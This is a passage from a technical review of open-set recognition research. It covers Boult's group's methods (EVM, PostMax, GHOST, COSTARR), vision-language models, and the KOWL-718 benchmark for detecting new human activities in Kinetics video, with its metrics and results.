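| Best unmanaged agent | 0.552 | 0.481 | 0.471 | 0.486 |

Management helps when there are few unknown classes with many pictures each. The paper also states that management significantly improved every algorithm and that managed agents did best with 25 unknown classes, but the published averages contradict both statements. The best unmanaged agent is slightly ahead at 25 classes and clearly ahead at 50, probably because an unknown class with only 50 pictures in the whole trial takes a long time to produce a cluster of 20.

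The group measured the effect of missing labels by comparing the managed EVM with a version that learned nothing and one that received the true labels. With five unknown classes, the median scores were 0.48 for no learning, 0.60 for learning without labels and 0.72 for learning with them. Learning without labels therefore achieved about half the gain of learning with them. With 50 unknown classes, it achieved a little over a third.

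The results also limit the case for self-supervised features. With five unknown classes, an agent using only self-supervised ImageNet features had a median score of 0.24, compared with 0.56 for one using only features learned from labels. The 0.60 above came from combining features learned from labels with self-supervised features from Places. Dhamija and colleagues had compared self-supervised features with features learned from just 50 labeled classes, whereas here the labels covered 1,000 classes.

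Some of the errors were arguably not errors. One agent formed a class of tree trunks and another of treetops, and lost points because ImageNet's labels divide trees by genus or species. The agent could not tell from the pictures which division people wanted. Jafarzadeh and colleagues concluded that the score alone is not enough if the goal is to match human labels, and that people should check the results.

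### Do unknowns need a special method?

Other researchers questioned whether open-set recognition needed special methods such as the EVM. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) measured the correlation between how well classifiers label known classes and how well they separate known from unknown images. It was 0.95 on small standard benchmarks. When the known classes were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled them and 0.63 for those that did not.

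Vaze and colleagues then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training and more varied images. They also replaced the softmax probability with the largest logit, the raw class score before softmax. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as logits of 4, −4 and −5, with 99.95 percent for the top class, although the evidence for that class is much weaker in the second case. With these changes, the classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

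They also found that the difficulty of a test depends heavily on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. The openness measure of Scheirer and colleagues does not account for this because it only counts classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake new classes for very similar known ones with high confidence.

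*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that methods based on logits succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A raccoon would get a low score because it lacks many of the features the network uses to recognize a dog. If so, these methods should fail on a photograph of a large dog with a small raccoon in the corner, because the dog has all the familiar features.

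Boult's group accepted that the simple baselines were strong but argued that it could improve on them. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues objected to the usual scoring method, which averages over all possible thresholds, because an engineer has to choose one. Their measure, operational open-set accuracy, sets the threshold using one collection of unknowns and tests it on another.

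They also found that unknown images tend to produce larger features than known ones in modern networks trained on ImageNet, the opposite of what earlier work had reported. In their example, the average magnitude of the feature vector was 3.5 for images of one known class and between 5.3 and 5.9 for unknown images that the network mistook for that class. The unknown images activated features that are usually quiet for the class. This complicates the familiarity hypothesis, because new objects can also produce distinctive activations.

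The PostMax method divides the largest logit by the magnitude of the feature vector, then converts the result into a probability with a curve from extreme value theory. The same rising curve applies to all classes, so it barely affects how the images rank. The improvement in separating known from unknown images must therefore come almost entirely from the division.

*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which Boult co-authored, abandons extreme value theory. It criticizes methods like the EVM because a few mislabeled training images can distort them and because they need resource-intensive tuning. It also cites *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the EVM and OpenMax do worse than some simple baselines on large datasets. The EVM results from the SAIL-ON years are therefore mainly of historical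 interest.

GHOST records the mean and standard deviation of every feature for each known class. For a new picture, it adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from its mean for the predicted class, and divides the largest logit by this sum. Suppose there are only two features. A dog with a logit of 10 that is half a standard deviation off on each feature scores 10 / 1 = 10. A raccoon with a higher logit of 12 that is two standard deviations off on each scores only 12 / 4 = 3.

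Rabinowitz and colleagues also showed that average results hide large differences between classes. As the threshold gets stricter, the classifier rejects far more images of some known classes than of others. GHOST reduces this difference because it models each class separately.

The group's next method responds directly to the familiarity hypothesis. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in a network's last layer suppress features that are irrelevant to the known classes but could expose an unknown one. Their score uses the features both before and after this suppression. In four tests with ViT-H, a large network, operational accuracy is 0.72 to 0.81 for a plain softmax threshold, 0.73 to 0.86 for PostMax and 0.76 to 0.87 for COSTARR, according to the paper's supplement. With another network, ConvNeXt-L, PostMax does slightly worse than the softmax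 threshold in one test. The special methods usually help, but a good classifier with a simple threshold achieves most of their accuracy.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text. To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of names, and the model chooses the name whose features best match those of the picture. The user can add a new class, such as "raccoon", by adding its name to the list, without further training.

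The model's training data probably included raccoons, so a raccoon is novel here only because its name is missing from the list. Under the formal framework, it would not be a world novelty if past experience includes the training data. It still fits DARPA's definition because it violates the assumption that the list is complete. Dhamija and colleagues' out-of-label classes were an earlier example of this kind of novelty.

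Broad training does not solve the problem of rejecting unknown objects. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Suenderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that vision-language models often label an object missing from their list of names with one of the listed names. Adding more names to the list made the models worse both at their ordinary task and at handling unknowns.

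Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, studied models that locate objects in a picture and name them from a list. These models give an unlisted object the name of a similar listed one or, if nothing on the list is similar, overlook it. A car's vision system might label a raccoon "dog" and fail to report a sofa lying in the road.

To find overlooked objects, Li and colleagues add an artificial entry to the list. They take the text features of the word "object" and subtract a multiple of the average features of the known classes, so the entry means roughly "an object, but not one of these". For unknown objects that resemble known ones, they train a separate module for each known class that rejects anything too far from a central point, similar to the distance-based rejection in Boult's early work. The system found more unknown objects than earlier methods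 on two standard benchmarks and did best on a new test with driving scenes. It can learn a new class by adding an entry to the list while the old entries stay fixed, so it needs no stored pictures of the old classes.

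## New activities in video

Boult's group tested its methods mostly on still images, and the main SAIL-ON study of new activities in video came from his collaborators. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2024), Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues built a test in which an agent starts with about 400 human activities and encounters about 300 more over time. The nine authors, who included Scheirer but not Boult, worked at Notre Dame, Kitware and PAR Government, a contractor in Rome, New York, when they released a first version in 2022. Part of the funding came through the DARPA contract that Kitware had announced.

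The paper still builds on Boult's work by applying his group's formal framework to activities, with the word "predictor" in place of "agent", and by extending the protocol that Dhamija and colleagues wrote for images. In the paper's first version, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) criticized that protocol for reporting only accuracy and for not measuring how quickly an agent reacts to novelty. They also wanted to score how well an agent sorts unknown videos into new classes, and to vary the share of labels it receives, because labeling is expensive.

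### The KOWL-718 benchmark

The test uses Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips of human activities. Its publishers released it in stages, with 400 classes in 2017, 600 in 2018 and 700 in the 2020 edition, so the releases provide a sequence in which new activities appear. Prijatelj and colleagues named their version KOWL-718, for Kinetics Open World Learning and its 718 classes.

The Kinetics releases sometimes label the same clip differently. For example, some clips labeled "brushing hair" in Kinetics-400 became "combing hair" in Kinetics-700. KOWL-718 gives each clip its most recent label but keeps it in the training or test set where it first appeared, so that no training clip later becomes a test clip.

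Kinetics-400 provides the starting set, Kinetics-600 the next five increments and Kinetics-700-2020 the last five. New classes generally stay in use after they appear. Within each release the most common new classes come first, which leaves enough clips to spread over the later increments. These are some of the steps:

| Increment | Known classes | New classes | Training clips, known | Training clips, new |
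|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 409 | 0 | 218,371 | 0 |
| 1 | 409 | 46 | 16,082 | 3,163 |
| 5 | 593 | 43 | 44,687 | 25,538 |
| 6 | 636 | 17 | 34,287 | 1,870 |
| 10 | 704 | 14 | 47,128 | 10,144 |

There are 630,524 training clips and 68,849 test clips. The paper's tables list 409 starting classes, but its description of the agents gives 407 starting classes and 311 new ones. Both versions total 718 classes. The new classes listed for the ten increments add up to 309, so 409 fits the data.

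Each increment then follows the same cycle:

1. The evaluation software gives the agent the new clips without labels.
2. The agent classifies them and ranks them by priority for labeling. It may also update itself using the unlabeled clips.
3. The software scores the answers and returns the true labels for 0, 50 or 100 percent of the training clips, starting at the top of the agent's ranking.
4. The agent updates itself again and classifies the clips a second time.

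When an agent receives all the labels, it still learns the right answer after mistaking a new activity for a known one, unlike in the image test by Dhamija and colleagues.

### Four subtasks and three measures

Suppose an agent knows "brushing hair" and now sees clips of people ironing and blow-drying their hair. Prijatelj and colleagues score four subtasks:

- Classification: the agent should name the known activities and answer "unknown" for both new ones.
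- Novelty detection: only the division between known and unknown counts.
- Novelty characterization, which the paper calls "novelty recognition": the agent should put the ironing clips in one group and the blow-drying clips in another.
- Reaction time: the agent should detect novelty soon after the first new clip.

For the first two subtasks they use three measures. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an agent whose answers have no relation to the truth. With only two possible answers, it is

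$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where *TP* counts new clips marked unknown, *TN* known clips accepted as known, *FP* known clips marked unknown and *FN* new clips accepted as known. The third measure, normalized mutual information, is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(Y;\hat{Y})}{H(Y) + H(\hat{Y})}$$

Here *I* measures how much information the agent's answers give about the true labels, and the two *H* terms measure how varied the labels and the answers are. NMI ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the names of the groups.

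The measures can disagree sharply. Take 100 clips, 10 of them new:

| Agent | Accuracy | MCC | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "known" | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Marks 10 clips unknown, 5 of them correctly | 90% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Separates the clips perfectly but swaps the two answers | 0% | −1 | 1 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the first agent from the second, which supports Dhamija and colleagues' criticism. For example, only 5 percent of the training clips in the sixth increment of KOWL-718 belong to new classes, so an agent that never detected a new class would score 95 percent.

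NMI suits characterization because it doesn't require an agent to know that people call its "unknown 1" "ironing hair". But it is unreliable when classes have very few examples. If most classes have a single clip, an agent that puts every clip in its own group scores close to 1 without having learned anything. The second increment has 539 test clips for 501 classes. In *SMART-Vision*, a survey that Boult co-authored, AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) therefore advise caution with the paper's NMI scores.

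### Reaction time

The reaction-time score combines two fractions: the share of clips that pass before the agent detects novelty, counted from the first new clip, and the share of new clips that pass. Their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2}{\dfrac{z+1-a}{d-a} + \dfrac{r}{m}}$$

where *a* is the position of the first new clip, *d* the position at which the agent first detects novelty and *z* the position of the last clip. The increment contains *r* new clips, of which *m* go by before detection. Lower scores are better, and an agent that never detects novelty gets 1.

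Suppose novelty begins at position 10, the last clip is at position 109, and the agent detects the novelty at position 30. By then, 20 of the 100 clips from position 10 on and 5 of the 50 new clips have passed, so the score is 2 / (5 + 10), or about 0.13.

Like the public code for the program's M1, this measure excludes everything before the first new clip, so an agent that answers "unknown" for every clip gets the best possible score. In the experiments, the agent also received a whole increment at once and could use later clips to judge earlier ones. A low score therefore doesn't show that the agent would have reacted quickly to a live camera.

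### Results

Prijatelj and colleagues took features from two networks trained on Kinetics-400, X3D (a convolutional network that processes space and time together) and TimeSformer (a transformer for video). They tried several classifiers on these features. The table gives the Matthews correlation on Kinetics-400 test clips, before any new classes were introduced.

| Classifier | X3D features | TimeSformer features |
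|---|---|---|
| The network's own output layer | 0.689 | 0.736 |
| Small neural classifier, 100 passes over the data | 0.689 | 0.734 |
| Small neural classifier, 1 pass | 0.674 | 0.724 |
| EVM | 0.470 | 0.494 |

The Extreme Value Machine, the distance-based classifier from Boult's group, did much worse than the neural classifier. It also needed too much memory and took 8 or 16 hours to train (the paper gives both figures). Prijatelj and colleagues dropped it from the later increments. But this comparison contained no unknown activities, so rejecting a clip could only lower its score. Prijatelj and colleagues acknowledge that it might have detected new activities better than the neural classifier later on.

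The full test covered two kinds of agent. One was the neural classifier trained for one pass, with a threshold for rejecting unknowns. The other grouped the features of each class with FINCH, the clustering algorithm that Jafarzadeh and colleagues had used on images, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group. It marked as unknown any clips that were improbable under all of these distributions, then clustered them into possible new classes.

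Every agent got worse as classes were added, even when it received every label. TimeSformer features were consistently better than X3D features, but extracting them took about 23 days on one graphics processor, compared with 30 hours for X3D. Receiving every label made little difference to the neural classifier's raw scores. Some of the other comparisons make agents that received no labels look better than they are, because these agents only have to tell the original activities apart and can correctly answer "unknown" for every activity added later.

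After receiving labels, the clustering method overfitted, scoring well on the clips it had just trained on but poorly on test clips. With full labels, it also classified almost every clip as known, so its detection accuracy nearly matched the share of known clips.

Novelty characterization was the hardest subtask, with most NMI scores below 0.1. The clustering method without labels did best from the fourth increment onward but never exceeded 0.4. It also had the fastest reaction time, probably in part because it output "unknown" so often. Its low correlation and NMI scores for detection fit that explanation.

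A separate experiment distorted the Kinetics-400 clips with blur, noise, rotation, vertical flips, color changes and color inversion. Both networks lost accuracy, most of all with rotation and color inversion, though blur barely affected TimeSformer. After a color change, X3D labeled a clip of people marching as "dancing macarena". These distortions count as nuisance novelties in video because the activity stays the same. The experiment measured only how well the networks still named known activities, not how often the distortions would cause a false report of a new one.

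Prijatelj and colleagues also used AVA-Kinetics, which annotates single frames from some of the clips. The agents were slightly worse at interactions between people than at body movements or the handling of objects. They tended to do better when a frame showed more actions or more people, and slightly worse when people filled more of it. The background may have helped them, but the researchers warn that the agents could also be relying on it too much. For example, an agent that uses the pool to recognize swimming may label any new activity in a pool "swimming".

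### Frozen features and earlier training

Neither feature network changed after the starting set. Prijatelj and colleagues blame the decline mainly on this. The networks had learned to separate the original activities and could discard details that mattered only for later ones. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why a better classifier cannot repair the loss:

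$$I(Y; g(\phi(x))) \le I(Y; \phi(x))$$

Here φ(*x*) stands for the features of clip *x*, and *g* is any classifier applied to them. The classifier's answers cannot contain more information about the true activity *Y* than the features do. For example, if ironing and brushing hair produce the same features, *g* cannot tell the two activities apart.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The number of classes grew from 409 to 718, which makes classification harder with any features, and the neural classifier got only brief training. Retraining the feature network at each increment would have helped separate these causes.

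Starting with a network trained on more activities might improve the scores, but it could defeat the purpose of the test. Kinetics-700, for example, includes labeled clips of people ironing their hair, so that activity would not be new to a network trained on it. Prijatelj and colleagues argue that such prior training invalidates any conclusion about how an agent handles novelty, and they ask researchers to report all earlier training. They used networks trained only on Kinetics-400 because those clips already form the starting set. Dhamija and colleagues had been less strict, as their "out-of-label" classes show.

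The strict rule makes the results easier to interpret but less representative of practice, where developers usually start with the most broadly trained network they can get. An agent built on such a network can still take the test, but its score then reflects what its earlier training covered more than how it responds to something new.

### Kitware's graph autoencoder

Under the same DARPA contract, Kitware also developed a method specifically for rejecting unknown activities. The method, described in *Reconstructing Humpty Dumpty* (Du, Shringi and colleagues, 2022), is based on the idea that a system trained to reconstruct the structure of known activities will reconstruct new ones poorly. Du and Shringi also worked on KOWL-718.

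The method cuts a video into short clips and computes two sets of features for each, one from the average values over the clip and one from the highest. Each set becomes a point in a graph. Two points are connected if their features are similar and their clips are close together in time. A neural network is trained to compress the graph, reconstruct its connections and classify the known activities. A large reconstruction error means the activity is probably unknown. On HMDB-51, a collection of clips from films and YouTube, the average error was 2.57 for known activities and 5.26 for unknown ones, though the errors for the two groups overlapped somewhat.

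Du and colleagues trained on about half the classes of each dataset and treated the rest as unknown. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random unknown video gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The averages over ten divisions of the classes were:

| Method | HMDB-51 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.6% | 84.3% |
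| Informed Democracy, the best earlier method | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Graph autoencoder | 78.5% | 94.8% |

On one split of HMDB-51, an EVM using the same clip features reached 69.2 percent, compared with 79.0 for the graph autoencoder. Unlike the first increment of KOWL-718, this test included unknown activities, so it is better evidence against the EVM. But the choice of features matters here too. AlShami and colleagues describe an experiment by Gutoski and colleagues in which an identically configured EVM improved significantly when the network had learned to place clips of the same activity close together.

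The graph autoencoder only separates known activities from unknown ones. It does not group the unknown activities or learn them, so it covers one of the four subtasks in KOWL-718.

### Later work on novel activities

AlShami and colleagues consider KOWL-718 the largest and best-defined open-world test for activities, but add that it can become a common baseline only if others adopt it. They also point out that nobody has settled what counts as a new activity. For example, if "swimming" is a known class, it is unclear whether the flailing of an exhausted swimmer belongs to it. Researchers usually avoid the question by holding back some classes of an existing dataset, and later studies have mostly done the same with datasets much smaller than KOWL-718.

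It remains hard to reject unknown activities much better than an ordinary classifier does. Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, tested agents given only one or five examples of each of five known activities. Their method subtracts the features of the closest known class from those of the new video and passes the difference to a small network, which accepts or rejects the match. With five examples per class, it raised AUROC from 77.1 to 81.6 percent on Something-Something V2, a dataset of detailed hand and object movements, but only from 98.0 to 98.9 percent on UCF-101. The network had trained on examples of unknown activities, but from different classes than those in the test.

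*Hi-OSCAR* (McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues, 2025) makes rejection more informative by arranging known activities in a hierarchy and assigning an unknown one to the nearest group. It uses data from wearable sensors instead of video. *Towards Open-World Human Action Segmentation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) deals with new actions within longer sequences of body movements, and *ProbRes* (2025) deals with activities filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

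Systems have become better at sorting unlabeled videos into new classes, but they are still much worse at this than at recognizing known classes. In *Video Generalized Category Discovery*, Safaei and Patel (2026) give their system labels for half of the videos from known classes, plus unlabeled videos from both known and new classes. Small modules in the network specialize in either known or new classes, and a penalty discourages abrupt switches between modules from one moment to the next. Safaei and Patel match the system's groups to the true classes in whichever way gives the highest score.

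| Dataset | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 92.6% | 65.8% |
| HMDB-51 | 71.2% | 33.4% |
| Something-Something V2 | 43.3% | 31.8% |

These figures are for a system that is given the number of classes. When it has to estimate the number, accuracy on the new classes of HMDB-51 falls to 27.2 percent. The task is also easier than KOWL-718 in that all the unlabeled videos are available from the start.

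The study gives some support to the concern about frozen features. Safaei and Patel built on an earlier method that adjusted only the last part of the network and reached 52.7 percent on the new classes of UCF-101. Light adjustments throughout the network raised this to 61.2 percent, and their other additions contributed the remaining 4.6 points. But the network had first trained on Kinetics-400, which covers some of the same activities as UCF-101, so not all of the "new" classes were new to it.

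This problem is greater for systems built on vision-language models. In *VideoTED*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026) call an activity novel if the training for the specific task did not include it. They trained a general model to break an activity into visible steps and explain how the steps fit together. On Kinetics-400, the trained model scored 78.7 percent on the classes used in training and 74.1 percent on the novel ones. The general model had scored 72.8 and 69.8 percent before this training, so most of the gap already existed and is weak evidence of how novelty affects performance.

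Results in this area also depend heavily on the test conditions. *Video-STAR* (2025) reported higher accuracy on novel classes than on other classes for both Kinetics-400 and UCF-101. When Zhu and colleagues tested the published model using video frames alone, it was less accurate on novel classes than on other classes in both datasets, with 64.7 against 69.5 percent on Kinetics-400. *Video-STAR* was designed to use additional tools, which may explain part of the difference.
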